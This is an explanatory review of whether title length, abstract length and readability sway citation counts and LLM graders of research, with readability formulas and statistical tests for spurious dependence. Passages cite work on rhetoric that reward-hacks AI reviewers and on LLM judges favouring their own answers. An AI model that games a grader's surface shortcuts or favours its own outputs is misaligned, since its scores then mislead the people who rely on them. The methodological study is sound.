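# Title length, abstract length and readability as shortcuts for judging quality, in citation studies and in LLM graders

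## The text features, the measures of quality and the graders

Universities, funders and governments grade research to decide whom to hire, promote and fund. Experts do much of this grading by reading. Where reading would take too long, evaluators have used citation counts, and researchers have more recently tested large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as graders. With any of these methods, a score can reflect how a paper is written rather than what the research found. Longer abstracts and harder-to-read prose tend to go with more citations, and some LLM scores show a similar pattern. Lengthening an abstract does not improve the research, but a paper with more to report may need a longer abstract, so the pattern alone does not prove that the wording misled anyone.

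### Counting words, sentences and syllables

A surface feature is a property of a text that a program can count without interpreting the text. Title length is the number of words or characters in the title, and abstract length is the same count for the abstract. Article length is the number of words or pages in the whole paper. These features are easy to collect because databases such as Scopus supply titles, abstracts and page ranges for millions of articles, and a short program can calculate the lengths. Authors can change the length of a title or abstract almost as easily.

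Studies measure text length in different ways. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, took the logarithm of the total number of characters in the title and abstract, so that a doubling counts the same whether the text starts short or long. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, counted only the words in the abstract. Both studies excluded the shortest abstracts because many belong to letters and other short pieces. Thelwall and Kurt's cut-off of 786 characters removed a quarter of the articles in their journals, while Kousha and Thelwall dropped the shortest tenth in each subject. Without a filter like this, a link between length and score could just reflect letters scoring lower than full articles. Page counts are a rougher measure, because journals fit different numbers of words on a page.

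A readability score is a formula that estimates how hard a text is to read from the length of its sentences and words. Rudolf Flesch published the best-known one in 1948:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In 1975 J. Peter Kincaid and his team, working for the US Navy, gave the same two ratios new weights so that the result would read as a US school grade:

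Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Gunning Fog index, which dates from 1952, also estimates years of schooling. In place of average syllables it uses the percentage of "complex" words, meaning words of three or more syllables, with exceptions for proper names and some common endings:

Gunning Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

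An abstract of 200 words in 8 sentences averages 25 words per sentence. If it also averages 1.9 syllables per word, its Grade Level is 9.75 + 22.42 − 15.59, or about 16.6, which corresponds to the end of a US bachelor's degree. Its Reading Ease is 206.835 − 25.375 − 160.74, or about 20.7, which is very hard to read, since plain English scores around 60 or 70. Gunning Fog also counts complex words. If 50 of the 200 words (25%) are complex, the index is 0.4 × (25 + 25), or 20.

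Harder prose has a higher Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level but a lower Flesch Reading Ease, so a positive correlation between citations and Grade Level and a negative correlation between citations and Reading Ease both associate harder prose with more citations. The scales also weight word length and sentence length differently. An extra tenth of a syllable per word raises the Grade Level as much as three extra words per sentence do, but it lowers Reading Ease as much as about eight extra words per sentence. The two formulas can therefore disagree about which of two abstracts is harder to read.

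Neither formula measures understanding. Splitting each of the example's eight sentences in two, without changing any words, lowers the Grade Level from 16.6 to 11.7. Shuffling the words within each sentence into nonsense does not change the score. "Let k be a field and let G be a flat group scheme" has thirteen one-syllable words and a Grade Level of 1.3, about the reading level of a six-year-old. A readability score is a weighted sum of words per sentence and syllables per word, which is a good reason to look at the two separately, as Kousha and Thelwall do.

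### Measures that stand in for quality

No dataset contains a paper's quality, so studies use a quality measure that should rise and fall with it. Each of the usual measures has its own gaps.

Citations are the oldest of the quality measures. Raw counts are hard to compare because citation habits differ between fields and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Kousha and Thelwall adjust for this with a Normalised Log-transformed Citation Score. They take the natural logarithm of one plus the citation count, then divide it by the average log value for articles of the same field and year. A paper with 19 citations has a log value of about 3.0, so if the average for its field and year is 1.5, its score is 2. The logarithm keeps a few very highly cited papers from dominating the average. The score still measures how much other authors used or mentioned a paper. They may have cited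 it for a handy method or to disagree with it, so the score is weak evidence of whether the analysis was sound. Citations also take years to accumulate.

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), at least two experts in the field read each research output and score it from 1\* to 4\* for originality, significance and rigour. These scores are about as close to a careful judgement of quality as large datasets get, but the REF's organisers destroyed the scores of individual outputs and published only how many outputs in each department's submission reached each level. Kousha and Thelwall therefore gave each of their 99,277 articles the average score of the department that submitted it. This method gives strong and weak papers from the same department the same score, which pulls correlations towards zero.

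They also had a smaller set of 500 articles in each of six health and life science subjects, with a score for each article. Those scores are Thelwall's own estimates of what the REF score should be, not the panels' marks. The "expert" compared with ChatGPT in that set is therefore one experienced evaluator, an information scientist. The departmental averages come from the panels' marks, but they don't show the scores of individual articles.

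Conference reviews provide many individual scores. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, including those of papers it rejected. Each submission gets around four reviews, each with an overall rating and separate scores for aspects such as soundness. However, the reviews cover only one area of research, and reviewers often disagree. The overall rating also covers a paper's presentation, so a link between wording and rating may reflect reviewers following the conference's instructions. Soundness scores are better suited to judging what the authors actually did.

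Most of the comparisons between features, quality measures and graders use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the papers on two quantities and measures how closely the rankings match. It runs from −1 for exactly reversed rankings, through 0 for no consistent relation, to 1 for identical ones. It suits LLM scores well because, as Kousha and Thelwall note, ChatGPT's individual REF-style scores are usually wrong and bunch heavily at 3\*, but the ordering of papers still carries information.

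### LLM graders and reward models

An LLM grader is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. The prompt is a written instruction followed by the text. Thelwall and Kurt gave ChatGPT the guidelines that human REF assessors had received, using whichever of the four versions fitted the field, followed by an article's title and abstract. ChatGPT replied with a short report. A program extracted the score from the report, and when its rules failed, Thelwall read the output and entered the score by hand. Some reports gave separate marks for originality, rigour and significance, which the program averaged.

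A single reply from a model is noisy, so Kousha and Thelwall mostly used the average of five requests per model, and then averaged across ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-5 mini. Averaging brings the ranking closer to that of experts and separates the many papers that would otherwise tie at 3\*. These models are older by the standards of late 2026.

In earlier studies that Kousha and Thelwall review, ChatGPT's scores matched expert scores more closely when the model had only the title and abstract than when it had the full text. An abstract cannot show whether the authors ran their analysis properly, so Kousha and Thelwall suspect that the scores rely on properties of the document unrelated to quality. Another possible explanation is that abstracts state what is new and why it matters, which covers a good part of the REF criteria, while a long article may make those statements harder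 to find. Either way, a grader that sees only a 200-word abstract has little to judge besides its wording.

A reward model gets its standards from examples. Developers collect judgements in which people prefer one text to another, then train a model to assign each text a single number, higher for the preferred one. In the usual set-up, the predicted chance that a person prefers text A to text B is

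P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the model's score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people really made come out as likely ones. Developers then use the number to train another model, pushing it towards outputs that score well. An LLM grader has written criteria that its user can edit in a minute. A reward model's criteria are whatever separated preferred texts from rejected ones in the data, and nobody has to have written them down.

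Those criteria can be personal. *TIGER* (2026) describes reward models for research ideas, some fitted to the ratings of two PhD researchers, who rated 2,000 ideas each, and others to ratings by LLMs. For each of five raters, the model fitted to that rater's own scores matched the rater's ordering of pairs of ideas more often than models fitted to other raters' scores. For one LLM rater, Haiku, it was 9 percentage points more accurate than a model fitted to another LLM's ratings. High accuracy on a test like this means that the model has captured a particular rater's taste, which may or may not be good.

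### How closely current models match expert judgement

For published articles, ChatGPT's scores agree moderately with expert scores. Thelwall and Kurt review earlier work in which the two rose together in every field except clinical medicine, and in most fields ChatGPT's scores tracked expert scores more closely than citation counts did. ChatGPT's scores agree only loosely with citations. In Thelwall and Kurt's own data, the average Spearman correlation across 26 fields was between 0.23 and 0.25 in each of the four publication years they could test.

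Research proposals are a harder test because they have no results to report yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time and the weakest about 41%, where guessing would give 50%. Only Fable 5 did measurably better than chance, by a narrow margin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general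 benchmarks of agent performance.

The human figure is somewhat inflated, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, barely above chance. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the models had no chance to confer, and someone replying for the benchmark agreed that a fairer comparison would be with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Extra reasoning time partly substitutes for discussion. It raised Fable 5 from 48% to 60%, but most of the other models gained little or nothing.

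*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a more favourable result from comparing LLM judges with two experts on 50 proposals from nine systems. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56 (here an ordinary Pearson correlation), and the three best LLM judges reached 0.51 to 0.59 against the experts' average. The paper concludes that LLM judges are a reasonable proxy for experts, which slightly overstates the result. The average of two experts' scores is less noisy than either expert's scores alone, so a third expert who correlated at 0.56 with each of them should reach about 0.63 against their average. With 50 proposals, the LLM judges' shortfall could be due to chance, but the figures do not show that they match experts. The material also differs, since proposals from nine systems probably vary more in quality than proposals from a single model, and wide differences are easier to spot.

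Some of the models' errors on the TASTE pairs have identifiable causes. When two proposals answered the same motivating question, the models' written justifications suggested that the models chose by fit to the question 42% of the time, although the instructions told graders not to focus on it. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two proposals, which does not change their quality, shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which tests LLM judges against expert comparisons of research ideas, includes a similar check on 500 comparisons for each of 11 judges. Ten of them picked the same winner in both orders in 70.6% to 92.5% of comparisons, and GPT-4o did so in only 45%, so some of the judges' verdicts cannot have rested on quality alone.

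## When reliance on a text feature is spurious

A verdict that changes with the order of two proposals is clearly an error, because order has nothing to do with quality. Abstract length is a harder case. Thelwall and Kurt found that articles with longer abstracts tended to get higher ChatGPT scores. This pattern has four possible explanations, and ChatGPT rewards length itself in only one of them.

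### Why longer abstracts might score higher

Length can be part of quality. If the criteria ask for a complete abstract, leaving out the sample size or the main result makes it both worse and shorter. Clarity more often counts in its own right, since some conferences ask reviewers to assess presentation.

Length can also be a sign of quality. A study with three experiments takes more words to summarise than a study with one. The extra words don't make the study better, but someone who knew only the word counts could guess a little better than chance which study was more substantial.

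A confounder can raise both abstract length and score. The obvious candidate is the journal, since better journals may allow longer abstracts. Thelwall and Kurt looked at the five fields where the link between length and score was strongest. In environmental science, a group of apparently prestigious journals had both long abstracts and high average scores. In three of the other fields (veterinary science, medicine, and agriculture and biology), an unusually large share of the lowest-scoring journals came from non-English-speaking countries. Some of these journals published mainly in other languages and supplied English abstracts separately, which may have shortened the abstracts. Some of their articles summarised a topic, such as dental disease in pet rabbits, for local practitioners and needed no account of methods.

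Finally, the grader may respond to length itself and give the same study a higher score when its abstract is longer.

Comparing articles within the same journal rules out differences between journals as an explanation. In those five fields, the correlation between length and score ranged from 0.28 to 0.45 across journals but averaged 0.11 to 0.25 within them. The weaker correlation could arise even if ChatGPT doesn't reward length. Some veterinary journals publish case reports and brief reports alongside full articles, and within any journal the better article may need a longer abstract. Thelwall and Kurt think that explanations other than bias could account for most of the link.

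### Spurious dependence and shortcut learning

A grader shows spurious dependence on a surface feature when changing the feature changes the score while the quality under assessment stays the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the idea a formal version. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been if the feature had the value z and everything else had stayed fixed. A grader f is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

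f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A grader that scores the same study higher for a longer abstract fails this condition.

Statisticians use "spurious" differently. They call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, as when a journal's standing explains both long abstracts and high scores. In a spurious dependence, the feature does affect the score, but without any change in quality. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom use the statistical sense either. Of 287 papers, only 12 relied on causation. Much more common criteria were whether a correlation would hold in new data (126 papers) and whether it was relevant to the task (104), followed by whether it was harmful (80) and whether a person would use it (53). Some papers were counted more than once.

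In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved. Similarly, a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did much worse on scans from other hospitals.

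Abstract length could work the same way, and checking a grader against experts might not expose it. Suppose a grader's reading of the text correlates 0.6 with quality, length correlates 0.3 with quality, and length and the reading are related only through quality. The best linear prediction of quality then gives the reading a weight of 0.56 and length a weight of 0.20. This prediction correlates 0.63 with quality, compared with 0.60 for the reading alone, so anyone choosing between graders by their agreement with accurate expert scores would pick the one that uses length.

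Despite that small gain, a strong study can lose marks just because its journal limits abstracts to 150 words. The gain also depends on authors not changing their abstracts in response, and Thelwall and Kurt warn that authors may start designing abstracts for ChatGPT if its scores come into wide use. Once weak papers have long abstracts too, length no longer predicts quality, but the grader still rewards it. In an example from Bell and Wang, tides and the brightness of the night sky both follow the moon, so either can help predict the other even though neither causes the other. That correlation is more dependable because no one can manipulate it.

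### Splitting the observed slope

A simple equation separates the legitimate part of the link from the spurious part. Write a grader's score as

s = βq + γx + e

where q is quality and x is the feature, here abstract length. Both are standardised, meaning that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The weight β measures how strongly the score follows quality. The weight γ is the spurious dependence, the change in score when length rises by one standard deviation and quality does not change. The last term, e, is everything else that moves the score, and the equation assumes that it is unrelated to both q and x.

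A researcher who has only scores and lengths can estimate the slope of s on x, which is their covariance divided by the variance of x. That variance is 1, and the covariance of q and x is ρ, so

slope = Cov(βq + γx + e, x) = βρ + γ

With β = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, the slope is 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35. Only 0.2 of it is spurious. The other 0.15 arises because better papers tend to have longer abstracts and the grader gives better papers higher scores. A grader with no spurious dependence (γ = 0) would show the same slope if ρ were 0.7, and the scores and lengths alone would not distinguish the two cases.

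The legitimate part of the slope can also be negative. If longer abstracts went with slightly worse papers (ρ = −0.3), a grader with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.15 would show a slope of zero even though it rewards length. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows both kinds of mismatch with artificial restaurant reviews. The word "pizza" can predict a favourable review because of who writes about pizza, even though replacing it with "sushi" changes no opinion. "Isn't" can reverse an opinion but predict nothing if it is equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews.

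Length accounted for 3.3% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores on average, and Thelwall and Kurt argue that any bias must be smaller than such figures suggest. This follows if ρ is positive, so that longer abstracts go with better papers, which their evidence about journals makes plausible. If ρ were negative, the bias would be larger than the observed link.

The term βρ covers length as a sign of quality and any journal effect that works through quality, but not a confounder that affects the score in another way. For example, ChatGPT's average scores differ widely between fields. If high-scoring fields also have long abstracts for reasons unrelated to quality, a pooled analysis will count the field difference as part of γ. Comparing papers within a field and year avoids this. The equation also assumes that length is not part of quality. If the criteria reward completeness, some of the effect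 of length should be counted in q.

### Association and excess association

The weakest test for spurious dependence is association, which checks only whether the feature varies with the score. Its result equals γ only if the feature is unrelated to quality and there are no confounders. Those conditions rarely hold for research papers, because stronger papers often have more polished and confident presentation too, as *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Association is still useful for screening, since a program can run it on a hundred thousand articles and pick out the features worth testing more rigorously.

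A stronger test is excess association, which asks whether the feature goes with the grader's scores more than it goes with expert scores for the same texts. The simplest version subtracts one correlation from the other. Another version is a regression:

grader's score = α + β × expert score + γ × feature

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a fuller form of this regression to check whether LLM judges favour their own answers. The feature was whether the judge had written the answer. In an illustrative example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own. A further check found that the judges' scores rose with length, but the link effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores.

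That result shows that the judges favoured length no more than the human raters did. Length may still have influenced both, because the regression would count a human preference for padding as quality. The test therefore needs experts who are not swayed by the feature. The experts and the grader must also apply the same criteria to the same material, and this condition fails when experts read whole papers and the model sees only abstracts.

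Veitch and colleagues help to justify holding quality fixed. They prove that when quality shapes the text and not the other way round, a grader that ignores a feature gives scores unrelated to that feature among texts of equal quality. The converse is false, so a grader can respond to the feature even if its scores show no such relationship. The result also applies to true quality, while real studies have only expert scores to measure it.

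### Noise in the expert scores

That gap between quality and expert scores is the main objection to the test. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and is linked to scores only through quality. The expected correlation between length and a set of scores is then 0.3 times the correlation between those scores and quality. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) derives this product rule for two measurements with a common cause. A grader whose scores correlate 0.6 with quality will show a correlation of 0.18 with length. An expert measure that correlates only 0.2 with quality, perhaps because every paper from a department gets the department's average, will show 0.06. The grader's excess of 0.12 looks like length bias even though length has no effect on its scores.

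Controlling for the expert scores in a regression does not solve the problem. In this example, the grader's scores and the expert scores correlate at 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the control lowers the link between length and the grader's scores only from 0.18 to 0.17. Controlling for true quality would lower it to zero.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the same problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a much noisier measure, reduced it only to 0.33. Across 10,000 repeats, controlling for the ratings led to a false finding of a link independent of temperature 92% of the time.

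A larger sample makes this worse because it estimates the leftover correlation more precisely, which makes a statistically significant result more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8 (a level that psychologists usually accept), a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false positive 25% of the time. At a reliability of 0.4, the figure is 76%. Studies of research articles are often this large, and a department-wide average is an imprecise measure of a single paper.

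Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false positives peak at moderate reliability, which would mean that a very unreliable control could produce fewer of them than a moderately reliable one. Zoh and colleagues trace that finding to the assumption that the predictor and the control are equally unreliable. When the predictor has no measurement error, a less reliable control always leaves a larger false link. Word counts have practically no measurement error, so in a test of text length, noisier expert scores will increase the apparent bias.

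Noise in a grader's scores can also hide real bias. If length correlates 0.3 with quality, and quality correlates 0.3 with the grader's scores and 0.8 with a careful panel's, then quality alone produces a correlation with length of 0.09 for the grader and 0.24 for the panel. If spurious reliance on length raised the grader's correlation to 0.19, it would still be lower than the panel's.

A partial remedy is to divide each correlation with length by the same scores' correlation with quality. In the unbiased example, both results are 0.3 (0.18 ÷ 0.6 and 0.06 ÷ 0.2), so the apparent excess vanishes. For the grader with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the result is 0.35 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.63, which reveals its dependence on length. However, it is hard to know how closely either set of scores follows quality. Having several experts score each paper shows how far they agree, but they may agree partly because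 the same surface features influence them all.

### When a rewrite changes more than the wording

Content-preserving rewrites are the strongest of the three tests and need no expert scores. A researcher prepares two versions of a text with the same methods, data and findings, has the grader score both, and averages the difference over many texts. In the notation above, the difference is

s′ − s = β(q′ − q) + γ(x′ − x)

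apart from random variation. If quality is the same in both versions, the first term is zero and only the spurious dependence remains. With γ = 0.2, cutting an abstract by one standard deviation costs 0.2, whatever the relation between length and quality in published papers. The premises are that the rewrite leaves the graded quality alone and changes no other feature to which the grader responds.

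Rewrites seldom change only what the researcher intended. Suppose the true effect of one extra standard deviation of length is 0.2. If padding also makes the abstract vaguer and lowers its quality by 0.2 standard deviations, that loss of quality subtracts 0.1, and the measured effect is 0.1, half the true one. If the longer version instead adds a useful detail that raises quality by the same amount, the measured effect is 0.3. *Penalizing Length* (2025), which examines automatic measures of translation quality, therefore uses separate experiments for adding correct content and for using more words to express the same content.

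The kind of padding matters too. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, lengthened students' short answers about handling difficult situations at work or in a team. Pasting in a second copy of the answer slightly lowered the scores from an LLM-based system. Adding about 40 words that restated the scenario made no difference, while adding a 12-word stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised scores slightly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) acknowledges that, because a language model wrote the filler in its tests, a judge's reaction to length may partly be a reaction to that model's filler.

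Human judgements may also reflect length rather than quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up, the researchers regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the best ones, and the lawyers' preference for the best documents fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

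If reversing the lengths simply reverses the effect of length, then half of the drop, 13.3 percentage points, is associated with length, and 7.0 points of the original lead over 50% remain. Yang and colleagues do not call the 13.3 points bias, because a longer legal analysis may contain more useful analysis, and because the regenerated documents were new texts that may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating expert preferences as free of length effects.

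Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a partial fix for unintended changes in rewritten text. When they asked a language model to make a negative film review positive, it also corrected typos, so comparing the result with the original mixed the effects of tone and spelling. They therefore had the model rewrite the positive version as negative and compared the two rewrites, both of which had clean spelling. The method gives the right answer on average if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the score whatever the tone. The first condition is doubtful for length, since shortening tends to remove detail and lengthening tends to add filler.

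Checking that a rewrite has preserved content is also hard for a full paper. Li and colleagues instructed their rewriting models to keep the methods, reported values and findings, but let them revise captions, tables and the presentation of results. Their program checked only structural items such as citation keys, labels, code and figure files. Calling such rewrites "content-preserving" therefore partly assumes that the models followed their instructions.

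### Readability and cautious claims

None of these tests can define quality. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness cannot be defined without knowledge of the subject, and Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which dependences are spurious in a given use. The choice need not be arbitrary if the analyst sets the criteria before looking at the scores, but some features of research writing are hard to classify as spurious or not.

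Whether reliance on readability is spurious depends on what is being assessed. Walsh and Ivan treat spelling, grammar and sentence structure as irrelevant in their test, which assesses skills such as teamwork, but note that the same features are relevant in a language exam. Research assessment falls between the two. The REF's criteria of originality, significance and rigour do not mention style, but a reviewer who cannot work out what the authors did cannot confirm that they did it properly, and other researchers will struggle to repeat it.

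A reviewer should not ignore clarity, but a readability score can change while the reader's understanding does not. If splitting long sentences raises a paper's mark for rigour, even though any specialist would have understood both versions equally well, the increase is spurious. A separate mark for presentation might fairly rise. A preference for harder prose is easier to call spurious, since hardly any criteria reward difficulty for its own sake. However, a rewrite that removes long words must keep precise technical terms.

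Cautious wording is harder still, because the strength of a claim is part of what a paper asserts. Suppose a trial estimates that a drug reduces pain by 1 point on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error from a slight increase in pain to a reduction of more than 2 points. "The drug may reduce pain" is then accurate, while "the drug reduces pain" overstates the result and should get a lower mark for rigour. If the trial was well run and the margin is only 0.8 to 1.2 points, both sentences are defensible and the choice is mostly a matter of style. Li and colleagues aim for the second case by asking for bolder or more cautious framing of claims that the evidence already supports.

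What the grader can see also matters. A grader with the full paper can check the results, so it has little reason to mark down a needless "may". If it has only the abstract, "may" is some of the little evidence of how strong the results were, and a lower score is a reasonable guess. The dependence is still spurious if the results are the same, and it penalises authors who are careful by habit.

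## Title length, abstract length and readability as predictors of citations

Most of the evidence linking these features to quality uses citation counts as the measure. Longer abstracts go with more citations in nearly every journal. The results for title length and readability are weaker and often contradict each other, partly because some studies compare papers across journals and others within the same journal.

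### Title length

The best-known finding is that papers with shorter titles tend to have more citations. *The advantage of short paper titles* (Letchford, Moat and Preis, 2015) compared title length in characters with citation counts for the 20,000 most cited articles of each year from 2007 to 2013. It used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of papers that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For 2010, τ was −0.07, so in a random pair of these papers, the one with the shorter title had more citations about 53.5% of the time, ignoring ties.

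Differences between journals accounted for most of that small advantage. When Letchford and colleagues adjusted titles and citations for the journal, τ for 2010 shrank to −0.020, meaning that the paper with the shorter title had more citations in about 51% of pairs, and for 2011 to 2013 no link remained. When they compared whole journals, τ for 2010 was −0.19, so the journal with the shorter typical title had the higher typical citation count in about 60% of pairs. They suggest that prestigious journals may limit title length, that less prestigious ones may publish incremental work under longer titles, or that short titles may be easier to understand and so reach more readers. An author would gain citations by shortening a title only if the last explanation were true, and that effect should also have been clear among papers in the same journal.

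The sample was also unusual, since it covered only the top 1.1% to 1.5% of each year's papers. In *Impact of lexical and sentiment factors on the popularity of scientific papers*, Sienkiewicz and Altmann (2016) studied papers at every level of success, using 4.3 million articles from 1995 to 2004 in more than 1,500 journals. They analysed each journal separately with quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits a line to the average paper, but quantile regression can fit one at any level, such as the line with 98% of a journal's papers below it. The slope of that line indicates whether citations of the journal's most successful papers rise or fall with title length. The table gives the share of journals with a positive slope, which means that a higher value of the feature went with more citations.

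| Feature | Least cited papers (2% line) | Typical papers (50% line) | Most cited papers (98% line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title length (characters) | 71.4% | 56.2% | 27.7% |
| Abstract length (words) | 96.5% | 96.7% | 83.4% |
| Gunning Fog index of the abstract | 62.9% | 68.2% | 72.9% |

Among the most cited papers, shorter titles went with more citations in 72% of journals, which agrees with Letchford and colleagues. Among the least cited papers, the pattern was almost exactly reversed. Sienkiewicz and Altmann conclude that papers with short titles are more likely to do either very well or very badly. In *Science*, the opposite slopes largely cancelled out, and an ordinary regression showed no clear link. An author who shortens a title to attract citations is relying on a pattern that applies only to highly cited papers.

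Didegah and Thelwall (2013), in *Which Factors Help Authors Produce the Highest Impact Research*, found something similar in chemistry with a different method. They studied about 16,000 papers from 2000 to 2009 in each of three areas. Their model has two stages, one for whether a paper receives any citations and one for how many it receives once it has been cited. In chemistry, each extra word in the title went with 3% higher odds of receiving at least one citation but made no difference to the number after that. In the other two areas, title length was unrelated to whether a paper had any citations, but among cited papers each extra word went with 0.9% fewer citations in biology and biochemistry and 1.5% fewer in the social sciences. Ten extra words in biology would mean about 8.6% fewer. (The paper's text calls this a 9.4% increase, but the coefficient is negative.)

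A title's content probably matters more than its length. In *The Lancet*, a typical paper whose title was one standard deviation longer had almost 40% more citations, compared with less than 4% more in *Nature*. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, longer titles went with more citations at every level. Titles in clinical journals often include the treatment, the disease and the study design, so a long title may just be a sign of a large trial. In ecology, extra words can narrow a paper's audience. *The relationship between manuscript title structure and success* examined about 2,400 papers published in *Functional Ecology* between 1987 and 2011 and found no link between title word count and citations, but papers with a genus or species in the title averaged 6.5 fewer citations.

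*An analysis of the titles of papers submitted to the UK REF* suggests that a longer title may give readers more information, up to a point, but interest them less. If so, a straight line describes the relationship between title length and citations poorly, and studies that sample different ranges of title length could find opposite slopes.

### Abstract length

The evidence on abstracts is much more consistent. Of the features Sienkiewicz and Altmann tested, the number of words in the abstract had the strongest link with citations, ahead of the number of authors. For typical papers, longer abstracts went with more citations in 96.7% of journals. But Sienkiewicz and Altmann fitted each feature separately, so longer abstracts may simply have belonged to papers with more authors or longer reference lists.

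In *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, Weinberger, Evans and Allesina (2015) tested common writing advice by measuring features of more than a million abstracts from eight disciplines over 17 years. They compared each abstract with others in the same journal and adjusted for the paper's age, its journal and its numbers of authors and references. Papers with shorter abstracts consistently had fewer citations, whether they measured length in words or sentences. The difference was largest in geology, where papers with abstracts one standard deviation shorter than the journal's average had 7.2% fewer citations.

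Didegah and Thelwall also controlled for several other factors, including the number of pages and the journal's impact factor (the average number of recent citations per article). Each extra word in the abstract was associated with 0.2% more citations in biology and the social sciences and 0.1% more in chemistry. They call the association minor, and per word it is, but abstracts commonly differ by 100 words, which would correspond to about 22% more citations in biology and the social sciences and about 10% more in chemistry. These figures are rough because the published coefficients have only one significant digit, but they are too large to dismiss.

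Bigger studies could produce both longer abstracts and more citations, but the size of the paper cannot fully explain the link between the two. In biology and chemistry, papers with longer abstracts tended to have more pages and references. In the social sciences, longer abstracts still went with more citations, even though abstract length was practically unrelated to the number of references and slightly negatively related to the number of pages. However, pages and references are crude measures of how much a study found.

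Weinberger and colleagues prefer an explanation based on search engines. Researchers may enjoy short, plain abstracts, but they can cite only the papers they find, and a longer abstract contains more of the terms they might search for. If so, the wording would cause citations without anyone judging the paper to be better. An LLM grader is given the abstract and doesn't have to search for it, so this effect would be no reason for it to reward length.

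Weinberger and colleagues did not test this idea, but they called for studies of whether style affects how easily a paper can be found. *Write Your Abstracts Carefully* (Spiero, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support. It studied software that ranks abstracts for people compiling systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. The software was worse at finding relevant papers when their abstracts left out information that reporting guidelines require. Complete information helped in that study, and adding words is only one way to provide it.

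By contrast, *The advantage of simple paper abstracts*, a prominent 2016 follow-up by Letchford and his co-authors to their work on titles, reported slightly more citations per paper for journals whose abstracts were shorter and used more common words. The study compared journals with one another, so its result can be true even if longer abstracts receive more citations within every journal.

### Readability

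The evidence suggests that abstracts that are harder to read tend to be cited more, but the links are small. Sienkiewicz and Altmann found that a higher Gunning Fog index, which indicates harder prose, was associated with more citations in about two-thirds of journals. The result was stronger for a separate measure of how varied an abstract's vocabulary was for its length, which had a positive slope for typical papers in 82% of journals.

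Didegah and Thelwall measured readability with Flesch Reading Ease, where higher scores mean easier text. In biology and biochemistry, an abstract scoring 20 points higher, a difference covering most of the normal range, was associated with about 6% fewer citations. They found no reliable link in chemistry or the social sciences. The earlier research they review is just as mixed. Among papers from five leading institutions, those with harder abstracts had more citations, while studies in marketing, psychology and education found no strong relationship. In medicine, papers with structured abstracts, which have labelled sections and are easier to read, had more citations on average than papers with traditional abstracts.

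Didegah and Thelwall suggest that difficult prose may seem impressive from a famous university but incompetent from elsewhere. They also suggest that harder abstracts may be more common in quantitative areas where papers attract more citations anyway. This second explanation doesn't depend on how readers react to difficult prose. It also fits the weak and inconsistent results in broad fields such as "social sciences", which combine subjects with very different vocabularies and citation rates.

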